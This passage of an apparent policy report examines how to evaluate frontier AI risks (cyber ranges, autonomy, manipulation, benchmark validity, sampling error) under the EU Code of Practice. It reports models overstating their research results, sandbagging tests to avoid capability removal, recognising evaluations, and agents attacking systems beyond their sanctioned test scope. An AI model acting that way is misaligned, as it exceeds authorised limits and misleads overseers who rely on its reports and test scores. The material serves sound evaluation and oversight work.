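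Single tasks no longer separate the leading models well. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks both in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85%. The two models were nearly level on avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. Newer test material can restore some of the difference between models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

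#### Simulated networks

A real intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order, across several machines. The AI Security Institute therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model starts with little access and tries to take over. An attack on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates it would take human experts about 20 hours. Zero Energy is much harder because it uses many recommended defences and its builders did not deliberately include a weak path.

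| Range | Result reported | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
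| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April figures come from The Decoder, which adds that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps is useful because it measures progress before any model finishes. Performance also kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the scores depended partly on how much the Institute was willing to spend. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the May figures. With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

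The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a much clearer difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of July, failed every time, and its two successors succeeded every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. The models also behaved in ways the Institute had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

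Zero Energy took five months to build and lost much of its power to separate the best models the first time they tried it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote the Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. Success rates aren't the only thing to measure, though. Constantin gives the median time and cost of a successful run:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
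| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both fell by about 60% or more between two models with the same number of successes. Cost matters for policy in its own right, since nearly anyone can afford a $168 attack.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network in Zero Energy and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A human defender might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours trying things out. The flat result on avoiding detection in Irregular's test therefore matters more than the two perfect scores beside it.

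#### Real flaws and hardened targets

The most direct evidence of danger is a model finding unknown flaws in software that people use. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, is based on this ability. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates that model family one level lower, at High. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the company's first model at the Critical level, and the rating brought stricter safeguards even for internal use.

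Outside testers don't entirely agree about that rating. The AI Security Institute thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but saw no successful attack on "fully hardened" ones. Both findings can be right, because Zero Energy, though well defended, may be less well defended than Irregular's toughest targets. The dispute is about how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI's definition doesn't specify this, so a regulator that used a similar threshold would need to name reference targets, much as the capability score needs a reference model.

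A high score also doesn't show whether attackers can access the ability. The Institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards for its tests, so the safeguards need to be measured separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at these rates, at least one would get through 59% of the time for Astra and 99.5% of the time for Sol. These figures are not estimates of real misuse, because real attempts are not independent and further filters protect the public version. But they show why a refusal rate means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI's system card sensibly includes a separate test in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model gets credit only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget.

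Sceptics have a fair point that these measurements have predicted little so far. Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos cites their observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of damage, but it doesn't justify ignoring the result on Zero Energy, a range that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5, could not solve at all. That result has already prompted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

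### Loss of control

People could lose control of a model only if it could work on its own for long periods and acted against their wishes. Most tests measure only one of the two.

#### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of autonomy. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes on its own half the time, where length means the time a skilled human would need. METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of this form:

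p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so a horizon of 10 hours doesn't mean that anyone could safely leave the model alone with 10 hours of work. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 10 hours and a b of 0.9 would complete about 81% of two-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks.

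As Vanschoren notes, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, or grew roughly 3.3 times a year. This trend made the measure popular with forecasters, but recent values are very uncertain. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough to be difficult for the model. If a regulator had set a threshold of 40 hours, a normal working week, nobody could have said whether the model exceeded it. The later Mythos and GPT-6 models are stronger, so testing them requires longer tasks, and measuring how long each task takes means paying skilled people to work on it for days or weeks.

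Even a precise time horizon would measure this risk only indirectly. A model that can spend a week repairing software could also spend that long on something its users never asked for, but the time horizon doesn't measure whether it would.

#### Automated AI research

Research on AI itself is the kind of autonomous work that matters most here. If models could design their own successors, each generation might arrive before people had finished checking the last. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and measured how much of the human method's gain they achieved. For instance, if the human method raised a score by 20 points, a model whose method raised it by 3 would get 15%.

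GPT-5.6 Sol got that result, and Claude Fable 5 got 2%. Both had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, and both wrote reports that overstated their results, which suggests that automated research can't be reliably judged from the write-up alone. The outcome is consistent with OpenAI's July rating, which put the GPT-5.6 family below the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

This sort of test does well on all three conditions. It is far from saturated, it measures the relevant step more directly than a time horizon does, and a score near 100% would give OpenAI a strong reason to reconsider that rating. However, each problem can be used only once. When Epoch AI tried two newer models, they had already been exposed to the human method. They did better but did not fully solve the task, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from memory rather than invention. Evaluators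 therefore need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries, and a single discovery is only a small sample of what researchers do.

#### What models do when nobody has told them to

The risk also depends on what a model tends to do, which propensity tests measure. In 2026, several AI agents attacked real systems outside their test environment when their only instruction was to complete a cyber evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this tendency safely. Another language model simulated the whole computer environment, so no action could do damage. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

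OpenAI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Its system card describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The scenarios probably explain much of the difference. An ordinary coding task rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas in a cyber evaluation the model is told to attack a target and trusted to stay within the permitted limits. The Institute had also turned off the classifiers that would normally block such actions. A model's behaviour can improve in everyday work but worsen where its new skills are most dangerous, and averaging the two would hide that decline from regulators. The Institute's scenario deserves more weight for this risk because it reproduces an earlier incident, while OpenAI's is better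 evidence of how the model behaves for most customers. An update to the system card acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

Monitoring can partly replace such tests, but models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI found when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

For loss of control, benchmark evidence is weakest on whether a model has both the ability and the tendency to misbehave. A model that breaks rules in a simulation may not be capable enough to get away with it in the real world, and a very capable model may never try. Multiplying separate scores for the two would not help much, since a model's behaviour in easy scenarios may not carry over to hard ones. Tests that give a capable model a long, realistic task with an opportunity to misbehave come closest to measuring the combination, but they are also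 the most expensive to build.

### Manipulation

The natural way to measure manipulation is to let a model talk to people and see whether they change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) did this with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, comparing the opinions of people who had talked to a model with those of a control group. Training a model to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. These methods mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

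If a modest amount of extra training can make a model much more persuasive, a regulator who tests only the released version will underestimate how persuasive a determined campaign could make it, especially when the weights are public.

Experiments like this meet the second condition only in part. Paid participants who have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot are more attentive than people usually are, and a changed survey answer may not lead to changed behaviour. Unless the researchers also check the facts, a model that persuades with good evidence gets the same score as one that manipulates with invented statistics. The harm also depends on how many people use the model. If a model swayed one user in 200 in a referendum, the effect would be too small to detect in a small trial, but with ten million users that would be 50,000 people.

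Companies have cheaper tests, in which a second model plays the victim. OpenDeception, which Vanschoren mentions, covers telephone fraud, product promotion and emotional deception. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations overnight. The tests measure how well one model deceives another, and there's little evidence on how that relates to deceiving a person.

Manipulation tests also separate models least well. The index that Emmerson and colleagues built from public benchmarks gives each company a score for every risk, where 100 is safest:

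| Risk | Lowest company | Highest company | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 9.4 | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| Cyber offence | 10.2 | 73.3 | 63.1 |
| Loss of control | 25.2 | 75.4 | 50.2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 26.7 | 59.8 | 33.1 |

The narrow range is more likely to come from noisy tests than from companies really being more alike on manipulation, because rewording a manipulation question often changed what it was about.

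Finally, the result of a manipulation test may not affect any decision. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but the company dropped persuasion in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. The Code requires its signatories to assess the risk whether or not they have a threshold for it, and the available tests are less developed than those for the other three systemic risks. New money would be best spent on repeated experiments with people, on the scale of the one by Hackenburg and colleagues.

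### Ranking the dimensions by their use to policy

A regulator that could ask for only a few results should start with tests of risk-specific skill, because 2026 results from such tests changed a company's rating and a government's advice. Resistance to misuse comes next, since it determines how much of that skill outsiders can use, but it comes last for a model with public weights.

Autonomy ranks above propensity mainly because its results carry over better from one setting to another. That order could change if propensity tests became more realistic. Reach would rank near the top if manipulation were the only risk, but it adds little to the assessment of a weapons risk, where one user may be enough to cause harm. General knowledge ranks last for judging danger, but testing it is an inexpensive way to decide which models need the other tests.

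| Rank | Dimension | Best current measurement | Decision it can inform | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk-specific skill | Hardened cyber ranges; laboratory trials | Which safeguards a model needs | Ranges saturate within months; trials are slow |
| 2 | Resistance of safeguards to misuse | Repeated attacks with a stated number of attempts | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release | Irrelevant once weights are public |
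| 3 | Autonomy | Unpublished AI research problems; time horizons | How closely to supervise a model, including inside the company | Few long tasks, so wide error ranges |
| 4 | Propensity | Simulations of incidents that have happened | Where a model may act without approval | Results depend on the scenario |
| 5 | Reach | Monthly users across all services | Whether a small effect per person matters | Unknown before release |
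| 6 | General knowledge | Exam-style benchmarks | Which models need further testing | No longer separates the best models |

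## Checking whether a benchmark score can be trusted

Any of the results discussed so far can be wrong, and the AI Office will often see only a number in a document. For example, GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, the set of hard science questions in the Joint Research Centre proposal. A reviewer would first check whether the test measures the right thing, then how the provider got the result, and then how much chance could have affected it. Chance comes last because a precise margin of error is useless if the score is meaningless.

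The Joint Research Centre knew about these problems when it published the formula. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies of what goes wrong with benchmarks. Three of these researchers also edited the collection that contains the proposal.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests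 to compare results.

These percentages are rough because pairs of experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.52. The review also leaves out tests that companies and institutes publish outside conferences, including many tests of dangerous capabilities. A benchmark can also be valid even if nobody has shown that it is.

A sensible test can mislead, as one of the reviewers' examples shows. AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may therefore not predict how well it handles problems with large, awkward numbers.

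Another way to check validity is to compare how different benchmarks rank the same models. Two bias tests should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a bias test and a reasoning test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the benchmarks often failed this check. Accuracy on BBQ, a social-bias test, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so it may measure reasoning instead of bias. This matters because companies often report no other bias result for new commercial models.

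Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. Two benchmarks can define bias differently and both be reasonable, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are invalid. But a regulator who reads "bias: 90%" needs to know which definition the score uses.

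GPQA-diamond scores are reasonably good evidence that a model can answer difficult science questions. They are poor evidence that it could guide a novice through an experiment, because written tests were of little use in predicting the results of the laboratory trial.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that repeated efforts to improve on a popular benchmark favour methods suited to that one test, which has much the same effect. They think contamination has probably raised scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured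 this drop by testing models on about a thousand new problems they had written to match the originals. Some models lost up to 8 points, but the leading models of the time lost very little.

Training can inflate a benchmark score even when the training data doesn't contain the exact test questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data helped little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to the test.

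The most convincing check is to write new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on the version with recent vulnerabilities. The drop suggests contamination, though the recent vulnerabilities may be harder. An evaluator could test for this by giving both versions to an older model whose training ended before either set of vulnerabilities became public. If that model does equally well on both, difficulty doesn't explain the drop.

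Benchmark authors can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can find the test and remove it from their training data. This only works if developers look for the string. Keeping some questions private is safer, as the industry consortium MLCommons does in AI Luminate, a safety benchmark that Vanschoren describes.

### Selective reporting

A provider can run a sound test many times and publish only the result it likes. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

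To measure how much submitting several versions of a model to a leaderboard can help a developer, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The margins of error explain the gap between the identical copies. Each score had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. With errors that large, the best of 27 equally good versions would, on average, score about 21 points above its true level by luck alone. Real differences between versions would add to this. The paper also simulates the effect, reporting about 100 extra points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so the experiment with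 identical copies is better evidence.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses that many of its authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard it studies. Its main recommendation, that the leaderboard publish every result and allow no score to be withdrawn, is sound regardless of who makes it. The paper also notes that the version of a model on the leaderboard may differ from the one customers get.

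A provider that wants to stay below a legal cut-off could submit the worst result from several versions or settings. The reviewer therefore needs to know which version the provider tested, how many others it tried and how all of them scored. Requiring the provider to name the version and the number of runs before it starts testing would be better still.

### Elicitation gaps

Poor elicitation can distort a score far more than luck does. In the failed test of DeepSeek-R1, it lowered the model's GPQA-diamond score by about 64 points. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that thorough elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model.

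The number of attempts matters here, as it does for jailbreaks. A model that solves a task one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. The higher figure is more relevant for a hacker, who can see immediately whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't, but less so for somebody following laboratory instructions, who may lose weeks to a wrong answer before anyone notices.

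Companies differ in how they report elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with what the Code of Practice requires. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and, for some CBRN tests, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

A reviewer can often spot weak elicitation in the results. Warning signs include scores below chance, frequent refusals, runs that stop at the token limit, and scores that were still rising when the budget ran out, as in the AI Security Institute's tests on The Last Ones. A score that was still rising is a lower bound on what the model can do.

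### Test recognition and sandbagging

All of this assumes that neither the developer nor the model itself has deliberately lowered the score, which is called sandbagging. The Code's definition of "deception", in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024), a study by the evaluation company Apollo Research, showed that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. The researchers gave models arithmetic problems along with documents about what would happen after the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they said that a high score would lead developers to remove its arithmetic ability. Because the researchers planted the motive, the experiment doesn't show how often models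 sandbag in ordinary tests.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, this distorts some evaluations more than others. A model that recognises GPQA-diamond as an exam still has to answer the questions, so recognition affects the score only if the model has a reason to fail. In a test of propensity, which measures how a model tends to behave, recognition alone can invalidate the result, because the model may behave well only when it detects a possible test. By 2026, system cards and outside evaluators' reports regularly discussed this problem, but no standard correction exists.

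There are several partial checks:

- Train the model briefly on correct answers. If it already has the ability and is hiding it, its score should jump after a few examples. If it lacks the ability, a few examples won't teach it advanced virology.
- Compare its behaviour in an obviously artificial scenario with its behaviour in a realistic one. A large difference suggests that it recognises the artificial one, though the scenarios may also differ in other ways.
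- Read its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. This is becoming less reliable as models' reasoning gets harder to monitor.

Reading the full records of a test can also reveal the opposite problem, where an agent scores well by going outside the test environment. Several agents did this during cyber evaluations in 2026.

### Sampling error

Even a flawless test includes some luck. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and a different set of 198 equally suitable questions would give a slightly different score. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

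√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of GPT-4o's score is √(0.439 × 0.561 / 198), or 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 6.9 points, so the true score could plausibly be from 37% to 51%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula weights GPQA-diamond at 3.27, so those 6.9 points amount to 0.23 on the capability score. That is more than the gap between GPT-4o (0.993) and either Qwen2.5-72B (1.108) or Mistral Large (0.942).

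The other three benchmarks add a little more, assuming that the evaluator ran each in full:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o | 95% margin | Effect on capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 6.9 points | 0.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 4.6 points | 0.09 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 2.7 points | 0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5% | 0.8 points | 0.02 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.25 here. GPQA-diamond accounts for about four fifths of the variance because it has few questions and the largest weight. Adding questions to it would improve the formula's precision more than any change to the other three.

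#### Comparing models on the same questions

GPT-4o got 43.9% and Qwen2.5-72B got 44.9%, a difference of two questions. If the two models had taken different sets of questions, the margin on that difference would be 9.8 points, because both scores would vary. But they took the same test. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. When two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is roughly

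√(number of questions on which the models disagree) / n

Suppose Qwen and GPT-4o disagree on 40 questions, with Qwen right on 21 and GPT-4o right on 19. The standard error is then √40 / 198, or 3.2 points, and the margin of error falls from 9.8 points to 6.3. Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 98 questions, and the margin would again be 9.8 points.

Calculating the standard error of the paired difference between two models' scores requires each model's result on every question, which a headline score doesn't include. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Miller, recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes requiring the release of question-level data. Asking for this data would be one of the easiest improvements the AI Office could make.

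#### Why rerunning the test is not enough

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise in benchmark scores. One arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and the other comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs of the test reduces only the first, since the questions stay the same.

The Joint Research Centre proposal calls for three runs of GPQA-diamond. If half of the variance came from the model's answers changing between runs, three runs would cut GPT-4o's margin of error from 6.9 points to 5.6, and a thousand runs would cut it only to about 4.9.

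Reruns are more useful when combined with pairing, because pairing removes much of the noise from the questions. In one of Wang's examples, two models score around 50% on HumanEval. In a simple comparison, the difference between them must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over reruns reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

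The relevant issue under the AI Act is how capable a model is, and the 198 questions are only a sample of what it might face. That would hold even if the law named these questions, although a provider could object that there would then be no other set to consider. Wang accepts the provider's reasoning for something like a driving theory test, where the authorities publish the questions and want people to learn those answers.

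Published margins of error are also often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. A reported margin of 7 points should then be between 12 and 18. One common mistake is to count five rewordings of a question as five independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* avoids this by treating all versions of a question as one unit.

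### The Code's standards for evaluations

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers most of these checks. Its final text requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and adds a separate requirement on elicitation. The three validity standards have an academic history: Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed them for EU evaluations the previous November. For a provider reporting a GPQA-diamond score, they would mean roughly this:

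| Standard | Meaning in the Code | What it would take for GPQA-diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test and free of flaws in the method. | A margin of error, a contamination check, repeated runs under varied conditions, and a look at the transcripts |
| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. | An account of how exam questions differ from the real task, and other kinds of test to fill the gap |
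| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. | Prompts, settings, token limit, code and question-level results, released securely to the AI Office |
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art techniques bring out what the model can do and reduce the risk of sandbagging. | Enough tokens to finish, and the tools and extra training that a relevant attacker could use |

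External validity is the hardest of these for a multiple-choice test to achieve. More questions and better statistics would make the score more precise, but not a better guide to what happens in a laboratory. Reproducibility is easier than it sounds, because the provider can give its material to the AI Office without publishing it. An evaluator can therefore keep questions private to prevent contamination and still have someone else check the result.

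The elicitation standard requires evaluators, at minimum, to match both the techniques available to people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study and the way customers are expected to use it. A company that sells its model with a web browser and a programming tool can't rely on a test that leaves those tools out. The Code also says that evaluators need enough time, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. They also need engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that lower the score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A careful review of R1's transcripts would have found the token problem.

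These requirements give providers a lot of discretion. The methods for showing validity are mostly examples, so a provider can choose others. The standards apply to the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before release and after certain changes, so quick automated tests during development don't have to meet them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more detailed, non-binding advice on designing, running and documenting tests.

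Sampling error matters legally under one provision of the Code, which reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The provider must show, among other things, that the model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". A small, noisy test makes this easier to argue because it rarely detects a difference, so the Code requires a wide safety margin for measurement error. The provider should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter and use enough questions to detect it. If two models' results differ on a fifth of the questions, a margin of error of 2 points on the difference between their scores requires about 1,900 questions, nearly ten times as many as GPQA-diamond has.

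### What benchmarks can still support

Benchmarks rank models more reliably than these failures might suggest. Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to all the scores in their table, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is more than GPQA-diamond's standard error of 3.5. Only 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order, giving a rank correlation of 0.913. Random error strongly affects the order of models next to each other in the ranking but has very little effect on the order of models far apart.

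Different capability benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues found that the rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test were often about as similar as those from two reasoning tests. This makes reasoning and knowledge harder to measure separately, but it supports combining them into a general score. Their results for safety benchmarks were weaker, so they don't support a general safety score in the same way.

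A comparison between models can also be reliable despite flaws that would invalidate an absolute claim. If some answers in the key are wrong, every model loses those points and the order hardly changes. Hobbhahn and colleagues need to know which model is ahead, not the most that each can do, so they ask only for reasonable tools in the agent benchmarks rather than the best possible set-up. A comparison becomes unreliable when an error affects one model much more than the others, as with R1's token limit, a contaminated training set or the best of 27 private versions.

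A provider needs much more evidence to claim that a model cannot help with an attack than to compare two models, because there is no second model to cancel out the errors. Weak elicitation and sandbagging both make a dangerous model look safe, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed attacks on Zero Energy show that it can take over that network, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there show only that it didn't succeed with the tools, budget and number of attempts it had.

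## Turning test results into decisions about release and safeguards

A company with a reliable score still has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. The AI Act sets no passing score, but the Code of Practice prescribes a procedure for making that decision.

### The procedure in the Code

The provider first writes its Safety and Security Framework. It must finalise this document no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. During development it runs quick tests at points of its own choosing, such as each doubling of training compute. A full assessment must follow before release. In the chapter that the European Commission published, the whole procedure amounts to seven steps:

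1. **Identify the risks.** The four named risks are always on the list, and the provider adds any others it finds. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
2. **Define risk tiers.** A tier is a level of risk described mainly by what a model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. A provider may use other criteria for the risks it added itself, but not for the four named ones.
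3. **Evaluate.** The provider runs its tests, including some open-ended ones, and also draws on sources such as past incidents and expert interviews. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The decision must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people manage to get around.
5. **Mitigate.** If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards, restricts access or withholds the model, and then repeats the assessment.
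6. **File the Model Report.** The AI Office must have it by the day of release. It contains the reasons for going ahead, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's output from each relevant evaluation. A provider acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version with its reasons.
7. **Repeat.** The provider updates the report when something materially undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident or a new tool for the model. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. For its most capable models it also updates the report every six months, with a few exceptions.

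The safety margin allows for gains in a model's score after release. For example, a provider might require a higher tier of safeguards for models that score at least 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model might score 52%. Customers' own tools raised the scores of its last two models by about ten points after release. The new model could therefore reach 62% in use, so the provider should apply the higher tier's safeguards now.

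### What the Code leaves to the provider

The Code does not define tiers for any risk, so the provider would choose the 60% in that example. CSET points out that providers also decide how much risk is acceptable. But they have to set their criteria beforehand, which should stop them from loosening a limit just as a model is about to exceed it.

A provider can weaken this protection by changing its Framework. It must explain the change in a log and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, but the Code does not require the Office's approval. A provider could therefore raise a limit shortly before a release, as long as it can justify the new one.

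Providers can also set different thresholds on the same test. In 2025 Anthropic set its threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test at 22.1%, the experts' average score. OpenAI uses a threshold of 31% on the same test, roughly what the best fifth of the experts achieved. A model that scored 25% would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither choice is wrong, but a regulator comparing the two companies' reports would need the scores themselves, not just whether each model exceeded its company's threshold.

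Providers also have freedom to decide what counts as enough evidence. The Code sets standards for the quality of each evaluation, but it has no rule for how many tests must agree or what to do when they conflict. The final risk estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

The Code is somewhat firmer about who decides. A provider meets the requirement on responsibilities if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. In October 2026 the European Commission gave providers a checklist for this requirement in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It had found that the requirement needed more clarification than the rules on resources and risk culture.

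### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Developers use test scores in two ways. The easier one is to rule out a danger. If a model can't fix a routine laboratory experiment, it can't guide a novice through a much harder one, so a low score on an easy test can be enough to rule out that danger. This only works if the skill is necessary for the harm and the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

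A high score on the same test does not show that a model is dangerous. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models with high scores on written tests gave novices little measurable help. A developer whose model scores high therefore has to run a more realistic and more expensive test, or add safeguards without knowing whether the model needs them.

In cybersecurity, the more expensive test can closely resemble the harm itself. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench was weak evidence because of possible contamination. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised and could intervene for safety, but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. OpenAI then asked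 it to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. It gained control of the operating system's core within 12 hours. Tests like these come close to OpenAI's definition of its Critical level, so judging whether a model has reached that level requires little inference.

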